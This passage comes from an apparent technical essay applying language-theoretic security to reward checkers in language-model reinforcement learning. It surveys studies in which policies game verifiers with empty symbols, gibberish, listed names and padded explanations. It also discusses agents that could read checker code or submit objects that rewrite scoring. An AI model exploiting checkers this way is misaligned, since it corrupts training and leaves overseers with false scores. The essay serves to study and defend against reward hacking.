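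The cascade's off-by-one errors come from its numerical comparison, which tolerates a relative difference of 0.01%. For a reference of 1,000, this allows a difference of 0.1, so the answer 1,001 fails. At 10,000 it allows a difference of 1, and at a million it allows 100. The cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers below 10,000 and accepted all 206 at or above it, so its average error rate of 16.0% combines a rate of 0% in the first group with 100% in the second.

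The audit involved no training. A model's real answers don't contain these rewrites in equal proportions, so two settings that disagree on half of the rewrites may disagree much less often on real answers.

### Bad inputs that a policy never writes

These arguments show that bad inputs exist, but not that a policy will find one. The harm a policy can do depends on reach and exposure. Fault C can be present throughout a training run without affecting it.

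One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey supports this objection. The original tests for MBPP, a collection of short programming problems, accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that a larger set of tests rejected, although only about half of these were wrong. Training with the original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20. The policy was already producing some false positives before training, but they did not become more common over 800 steps.

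The four conclusions can't predict what a policy will learn, as the objection says, but a guarantee about all inputs stays valid when the policy changes, while a measurement of one policy may not. A recogniser that rejects every answer without a number will still do so at step 300, for the next model, and for an agent that has read its code. Low exposure at the start of training doesn't guarantee low exposure in any of these cases. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Moya and colleagues proved that the record can look the same whether or not the policy has found the bad inputs, so good scores during training don't show that it has missed them.

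Conclusion 1 supports closing weird states instead of banning particular inputs. Dullien prefers defences that detect large classes of weird states and stop the program, because an attacker can often work around a defence against one technique. For fault A, this means starting the reward at 0 and raising it only after a successful comparison. A filter for empty answers might miss an answer that is just a comma, which the checker strips before comparing. Conclusion 1 does not rank the faults, so a team with limited time still needs to estimate exposure to decide which to repair first.

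Conclusion 2 holds less well against a learner. The program P in the proof runs an unrelated program before squaring a number, and a policy has little reason to write anything like that. LangSec's *The Tower of Babel* repeats the warning that testing can't secure such a program. The warning is sound against someone who can search for the one remaining hole, but too pessimistic about a policy. In the MBPP study, sampling 16 programs per task was enough to predict where the tests would reward wrong code, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false positives. Teams should therefore keep improving their tests, without treating a pass as proof that a program is correct.

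The advice from conclusion 4 depends on what the policy can submit. A small model that writes one line of text will practically never produce a working pickle attack, and a checker that only reads text wouldn't run it anyway. But every evaluation of an agent that submits programs or stored objects runs the agent's code. Separation is worthwhile for such an agent even before anyone has seen an exploit, because code that alters the checker can invalidate every later score, including the scores a team would use to look for the problem.

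Under conclusion 5, scores meant to be comparable should come from the same checker, with the same version and settings. Otherwise, if a policy learns to put a full stop after its answers, a change of parser alone might make it appear better or worse at mathematics. However, a second checker meant to find the first one's mistakes should not be equivalent to it. Any of the other three checkers in Xin's audit would have marked 10,001 wrong when the correct answer was 10,000. Gupta and Joshi report that responses on which checkers disagreed were mostly wrong, so a team could begin its manual inspection with those. But adding more checkers of the same kind may not help much. In another study they cite, nine language-model judges made such similar mistakes that they were worth only about two independent votes.

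## LangSec conclusions that change against a learner

Conclusions 3 and 6 and the worst-case standard, unlike the other four conclusions, assume something about the sender. Conclusion 3 recommends withholding computing power because an attacker wants to run their own computations, but a policy only needs its input to be accepted. Conclusion 6 allows strict parsing to reject some honest messages because their senders can correct them, but a policy writes the honest answers as well as the exploits. The worst-case standard assumes an adversary who can go straight to the one harmful input, which is rare enough that a policy may never produce it. This advice therefore needs to be tested again for policies.

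### Evidence for the least power

Conclusion 3 is that designers should use the least powerful input language that is sufficient for the task. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of this for reward checkers. It compares rule-based checkers for mathematics, which resemble the invented checker, with language models that act as judges. A generative judge writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, so the response it reads can influence that reasoning. In LangSec terms, the response steers far more computation in the judge than in a rule-based checker.

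The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, first with rules alone and then with a second checker for answers the rules had rejected. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o independently graded responses to 1,000 training problems. With rules alone, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades. When the second checker was a judge the researchers had fine-tuned for the job, the reward jumped at around iteration 450, and GPT-4o's grades later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish. As in Lyu and colleagues' runs, the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict this failure.

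| Checker for answers that the rules reject | Accepts empty symbols such as "{" | Exploited in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | not tested | no |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, as released | 23.6% | no |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a judge | 29.5% | yes |
| xVerify-3B-Ia, which gives only a verdict | 0.2% | no |

xVerify is a language model too, but it gives its verdict without writing any reasoning. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. This supports conclusion 3, because the response has less to steer when the checker's only output is a yes or no. The comparison isn't clean, since xVerify also differs from the fine-tuned judge in size and training data. Some large judges that do write reasoning were hard to fool as well. Qwen2.5-72B accepted at most 1.3% of the strings in each of six representative groups.

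The fine-tuned judge also undid the rules' protection, because a strict parser followed by a lenient one accepts any input that either one accepts. The judge received exactly the answers that the rules had rejected, so the policy could reach it by writing something that was obviously not a number.

### A simple language can describe the wrong thing

A finite automaton with seven states can detect whether a response contains the word "python". Few input languages are simpler, but in the experiments on credit assignment, a policy's accuracy fell to 0.6% because a checker rewarded this word. A better parser would not have helped, because the checker already recognised the word perfectly.

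*Mismorphism*, a LangSec paper by Anantharaman, Kothari and colleagues, provides a vocabulary for separating such cases. It describes how a designer's idea becomes a specification and the specification becomes code, with room for error at both steps. A mismorphism is a disagreement about whether a statement is true, either between two people or between a person and reality. The paper's example is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL. The specification required the program to check a length field, but the code did not.

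For a reward checker, the statement in question is "this response deserves a reward". The checker has a parser fault if its code disagrees with the written grammar, and a specification fault if the code follows the grammar but the grammar doesn't capture what the team wanted. If a flawless new program written from the same specification would still accept the response, the fault is in the specification. Such a program would reject the exploits of faults A, B and C, so all three are parser faults. It would still reward a policy that guessed the right integer without solving the problem, so that is a specification fault. LangSec's methods mainly make the code match the grammar.

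Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a specification fault in a checker that runs logic programs. Each puzzle describes several trains and labels them eastbound or westbound. The model must write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The checker runs the rule and accepts it if it labels every train in the puzzle correctly. A model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. The checker reads and runs this list correctly, but the list doesn't explain the labels or help classify any other train.

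The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps. The ordinary checker rewarded one copy. The other copy's checker renamed all the trains and cars in the puzzle before running each rule, so a genuine rule still worked but a list of the old names failed. The researchers scored both runs with both checkers, on a scale up to 10. The two scores separated at around step 250 and ended about 3.5 points apart for the copy trained with the ordinary checker, but stayed together for the other copy.

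Renaming needs no extra computing power, since the checker runs the same kind of program on a different puzzle. A grammar that forbade names for individual trains and cars would probably have worked too, and conclusion 3 recommends this kind of restriction. But a designer would only think of forbidding names after realising that a policy could cheat by listing them. Neither measure would stop a policy that listed the eastbound trains by their full descriptions, because renaming leaves descriptions unchanged. A limit on the rule's length might help against this, since the task asked for a minimal rule.

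Specification faults remain even when the parser is excellent, as in formal proof checking. Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, gives near certainty that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it doesn't check whether that statement expresses the intended problem. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), the audit of five Lean benchmarks mentioned earlier, ran automated checks on 13 versions of them, with about 10,000 problems in total. Its 4,833 findings are not an error rate, because some versions are copies of others and many findings are only warnings.

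Several of the errors come from Lean's conventions. In Lean, subtracting natural numbers never gives a result below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore mean something different in Lean. In one problem, the translator wrote a condition that nothing can satisfy. Any conclusion follows from such a condition, so a trivial proof was enough.

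For comparison, the same audit describes a parser fault in Lean versions before 4.20.0. The apply? command could report success even though the theorem had not passed the kernel's ordinary check. At least three proofs claimed by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. Fixing it protected every benchmark that used the new version, whereas a badly translated theorem has to be found and corrected individually.

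### Corrupting one stage at a time

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of the two kinds of fault. In its task, a small program allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool, the target and the user's role. A 4-billion-parameter model has to explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a computer can work out exactly which features determine each decision. The exact checker rewards the model for citing these features and lowers the score for superfluous ones.

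The researchers then corrupted one stage of the checker per run and trained for 150 steps. They measured the true score with the exact checker on programs the model had not seen in training. It started at 0.731. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs.

| Checker used in training | Where the fault lies | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checker | none | 0.838, 0.905 |
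| Accepts any set of features that suffices to fix the decision | specification | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Ignores superfluous features | specification | 0.692 |
| Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | specification | 0.714 |
| Uses an outdated program with one rule missing | specification | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | parser | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | parser | 0.678, 0.648 |
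| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | parser | 0.641 |
| Has a language model pick out the cited features | parser | 0.865 |

Citing every feature is always sufficient to determine the decision. When the checker accepted any sufficient set of features, the policy padded its explanations, and the average number of cited features rose from between 5 and 6 to 7.5 in one run and 8.6 in the other. On unseen programs, the corrupted checker scored the policy from the first run at 0.940, while the policy's true score was 0.667. The policy also padded its explanations when the checker ignored superfluous features.

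These results don't follow the order conclusion 3 suggests. A simple test for sufficiency misled the policy, while a language model, by far the most powerful component in the table, did no measurable harm. The language model, however, had only one run and only had to find the cited features. Misreading 15% of the features lowered the true score about as much as the sufficiency test did, so the results don't show that specification faults always do more harm. But random misreading gave the policy nothing to exploit, and the number of citations did not climb as it did with the sufficiency test.

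The size of the damage is uncertain. Training with the sufficiency test gave a true score that was, on average, 0.218 lower than training with the exact checker. In ten further runs with different software, the gap was only 0.017 to 0.096, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain why it was smaller.

Conclusion 3 therefore remains good advice for avoiding parser faults. A short grammar also makes specification faults easier to see, because a colleague can read it and ask what else it would accept. But the language has to be able to express the property the team wants, and simple rules sometimes can't. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong language-model checker becomes highly important for training when answers are harder to verify.

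### Strict rejection when the attacker is also the honest user

Rejecting malformed input, as conclusion 6 advises, does little harm when the attacker is human, because the honest users are different people and rarely need the odd formats that an attack depends on. In training, the same policy produces both the exploits and the honest answers, and every rejection changes it. Suppose three of eight responses are correct, but the checker rejects one of the three because of a comma. The two accepted responses get an advantage of +1.62, and the third gets −0.54, the same as the five wrong ones. The update makes both the comma and the correct working before it less likely.

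Such rejections are common. According to Gupta and Joshi, *TinyV* (2025) examined about 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. Most of the correct ones differed from the reference only in language, formatting or notation.

This figure is the share of rejections that were mistaken, which differs from the share of correct answers that the checker rejected. A diagram in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) blurs the two. Suppose 817 of 1,000 responses are correct and the checker rejects 14% of them, the average that Huang and colleagues measured for rule-based checkers. If it also rejects all 183 wrong responses, about 114 of its 297 rejections are mistaken, or 38.5%, even though it accepts 86% of the correct responses.

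The effect on training is moderate. Gupta and Joshi report that correcting the false negatives in the *TinyV* experiments raised average accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. In Huang and colleagues' main experiment, adding the released model as a second checker raised the average from 55.0% to 57.3%, but training took 25.7% longer. On general science questions, where the rules accepted only 47% of correct answers, the gain was 3.6 points.

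A formula from Cai and colleagues helps to explain why false negatives don't do more damage. Let ρ₀ be the probability that the checker accepts a wrong response, and ρ₁ the probability that it rejects a correct one. If r is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and the errors are otherwise random, the expected reward is

ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)r.

With ρ₀ = 0 and ρ₁ = 0.14, a correct response scores 0.86 on average and a wrong one scores 0. The signal is weaker, but it still rewards correct responses over wrong ones.

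Errors that depend on the format are systematic, but the policy can learn to avoid them. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that learned to put answers in the box that the Math-Verify library looks for. The policies in the arithmetic experiments likewise learned to leave out the rejected formula code. The team can speed up this learning by stating the format in the prompt or by fine-tuning the starting policy on examples. Postel had to tolerate other people's software because he couldn't rewrite it, but here the sender is the model, which the team can change through training.

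The policy can only learn the format if some of its answers already use it. Suppose it solves a problem 30% of the time and writes a fifth of its correct answers in the required format. A strict checker then accepts 6% of responses, and 39% of groups of eight responses contain at least one success. A lenient checker would give mixed scores in 94% of groups. On a problem that the policy solves only 1% of the time, the share of groups with at least one success falls from 7.7% with the lenient checker to 1.6% with the strict one. Strictness therefore hinders learning most on hard problems early in training, when a few examples of the format would help most.

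The policy can't avoid every mistaken rejection by changing its habits. For example, the checker may reject a correct answer of 90° because the reference is 0.5π, but the reference for the next problem may be in degrees. The policy can learn even less from a wrong reference, because it can earn the reward only by repeating the error. Strict rejection therefore works best for answers with a single permitted spelling, such as an integer in digits. When a correct answer has many equivalent forms, the checker has to compare its meaning with that of the reference.

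The invented checker is an easy case. If the team required exactly one answer line containing only digits, the checker would reject the exploits of all three faults. Number words and repeated answer lines are so rare that banning both would affect at most 0.2% of the starting policy's responses. Banning commas might affect more responses at first, but the policy could soon learn to leave them out.

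### Choosing between two kinds of error

When a team has to accept either false positives or false negatives, the evidence slightly favours a strict checker. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on programming tasks in which two faulty checkers had the same value of 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. Training with mostly false negatives gave a final score of 16.0, compared with 14.6 for mostly false positives and 20.8 for a sound checker. Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that checkers that score too generously do 2.3 times as much damage as checkers that score too harshly, for the same amount of misranking. Their replication gave 3.2 times, but with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. But they also cite an experiment on school word problems in which random false negatives did more damage than random false positives.

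A strict checker is easier to justify when the policy can learn to trigger false positives. In the experiments above, false negatives lowered accuracy by two to four points, while an exploited checker can destroy nearly all of a policy's accuracy. So a team may reasonably give up a few points to avoid an exploit it can't yet rule out.

A second checker can recover some of those points, depending on how the team uses it. *TinyV* consults a small language model when the rules reject an answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, this adds 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per step, but nobody has reported how often the small model accepts wrong answers. Huang and colleagues also used their fine-tuned judge on answers the rules had rejected, and the policy exploited it.

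One of Cai and colleagues' methods uses the second checker more safely. It sends the checker a random sample of the rejected responses and uses the verdicts only to estimate ρ₁. In the update, each rejected response then gets the weight ρ₁ − 1 and each accepted response gets ρ₁. A response that the second checker wrongly accepts slightly changes the weights for all responses but earns no individual reward, so training is unlikely to favour it over other rejected responses. According to Gupta and Joshi, correcting rewards with real checkers in Cai and colleagues' study produced gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rules alone.

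### From the worst case to expected damage

Under the worst-case standard, the three faults in the invented checker are equally urgent. To estimate how much accuracy a particular run will lose, a team can instead multiply the chance that the policy learns each exploit by the accuracy that would be lost if it did. Exposure is a rough guide to that chance. Fault A has an exposure of 2.56, which is 10,000 times that of fault B and about a quadrillion times that of fault C. The loss would probably be similar for all three, because each can be exploited on every problem without any correct working.

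Testing the checker alone would not produce this ranking. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing reward checkers for code defects before training. A fuzzer such as AFL might find fault B early, although the policy would probably never reach it.

Huang and colleagues found that the released judge accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time, but their policy did not exploit this. They suggest that the policy was too weak to do so. However, in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a smaller policy exploited the same judge after fine-tuning had taught it to write empty symbols. It is therefore more likely that Huang and colleagues' policy rarely tried empty symbols than that it was unable to use them.

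A checker's ranking errors are also not enough to predict the damage it does. In Arunkumar and colleagues' initial audit, the checker that ignored the reasons did no better than chance at telling a good explanation from a bad one. The sufficiency test preferred the worse explanation only 21% of the time, yet it lowered the true score more. The policy nearly always stated the right decision, so the checker that ignored reasons gave every response in most groups the same score, which left the policy nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps.

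### When the worst case returns

Exposure depends on the policy and the run, so the ranking can change when either changes. The following table gives the exposures of the three faults in four invented situations. The stronger policy leaves only 1 answer in 1,000 empty, but it deliberately tries odd combinations in 1 response in 100, and 1 in 20 of these attempts triggers fault B. The agent opens the checker's source file in 5% of its responses and copies the secret string in half of those.

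| Situation | Fault A | Fault B | Fault C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 2.56 | 0.000256 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Ten times as many responses per step | 25.6 | 0.00256 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Stronger policy | 0.256 | 0.128 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Agent that can read the code | 2.56 | 0.000256 | 6.4 |

Sampling more responses per step raises every exposure by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Fault B would need 7,500 times as many responses per step to reach 1.92, the lowest exposure at which an exploit spread in Lyu and colleagues' main runs. With the stronger policy, faults A and B have almost the same exposure. Access to the code moves fault C from last place to first. For an agent that reads source files, the worst-case standard is again a reasonable starting point, because a fault that is easy to see in the code may be easy to exploit.

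Greater ability doesn't always bring a learner closer to the worst case. Helff and colleagues gave 1,000 train puzzles to finished models, which could pass some by the shortcut of listing names. GPT-5 mini passed none this way at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and more than 80 at high effort. The much weaker GPT-5 nano used the shortcut 368 times, while GPT-5 used it only 4 times because it solved more puzzles properly and rarely needed it.

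Longer training may have a similar effect. Olmo 3 with 32 billion parameters never used the shortcut, but Olmo 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning, used it 13 times. These counts are weaker evidence than the experiment with the two checkers because they come from tests rather than training runs, and because OpenAI has not published how it trained its models.

The worst case also matters again when a single exploit can do lasting harm. For example, a stored object that rewrites the scoring code has to succeed only once. A rate of one success in a thousand steps would be too high for such a fault, even though an ordinary exploit at that rate would probably never spread.

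### Patching as a sequence

Once a team repairs the most exposed fault, the next most exposed one may take its place. In the original invented run, repairing fault A is enough in practice, because fault B's exposure is only 0.000256. With the agent that can read the code, repairing fault C leaves fault A with an exposure of 2.56, high enough to spread. The team would need at least two repairs, and the second problem might not appear in the training record until the first was gone. Exploits hidden this way can have higher acceptance rates than the first one, as the later takeovers in the mathematics runs did. The choice of repair also matters. In the small multiplication model, removing one widely accepted wrong answer beat removing 64 scattered ones by 38 points.

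A repair can succeed for one policy and still fail the worst-case standard. Gupta and Joshi report that researchers hardened language-model judges, which a policy had fooled with empty responses, by fine-tuning them on strings found by an automated search. Over ten runs, the average number of rewarded wrong responses fell from 655 to 42, and across two sets of problems the repair prevented all eight collapses. A new search then found strings that the hardened judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. Someone who could run such a search would still get through, but the policy did not exploit a replacement enough to cause another collapse.

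According to Gupta and Joshi, hardening the checkers in Thaman's benchmark reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed as many tasks as before. This result is less reassuring for a model that is still learning, because the models tested were not trained between the two measurements and so had no opportunity to learn a new exploit through reward.

Early repairs are easier because an exploit can help itself to spread. Moya and colleagues derived a condition for this in an idealised form of training with very small steps. Let q be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. This share grows when

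L + qD > 0.

L, which can be positive or negative, describes whether updates that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour wrong accepted responses over correct ones. D, which is never negative, measures how differently the parameters affect the two kinds of accepted response. If L is −0.1 and D is 1, the exploit shrinks while it makes up less than 10% of the accepted responses and grows once it makes up more. The real threshold moves during training because L and D change with the policy, but the example shows why a repair at 5% can be much easier than one at 50%.

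If the exploit already dominates the policy's responses, repairing the checker and continuing to train may not remove it. On the invented problem that the policy can't solve, 99.6% of the responses are empty after training. Once the checker rejects empty responses, every response scores 0, so every advantage is 0 and that problem provides no training signal against them. Only 0.4% of the responses are non-empty, so a sample would also make the remaining faults look about 250 times less exposed than they were at the start. It is safer to return to a checkpoint from before the exploit spread, repair the checker, and measure the exposures again from there.

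A strict answer format avoids this sequence for parser faults. Requiring one line of digits closes faults A, B and C together, so the team doesn't have to predict which would have come first. Specification faults rarely have such a simple fix, because a wrong answer can have the right form. For those, the team has to keep sampling responses that the checker accepts and comparing them with what the team wanted.
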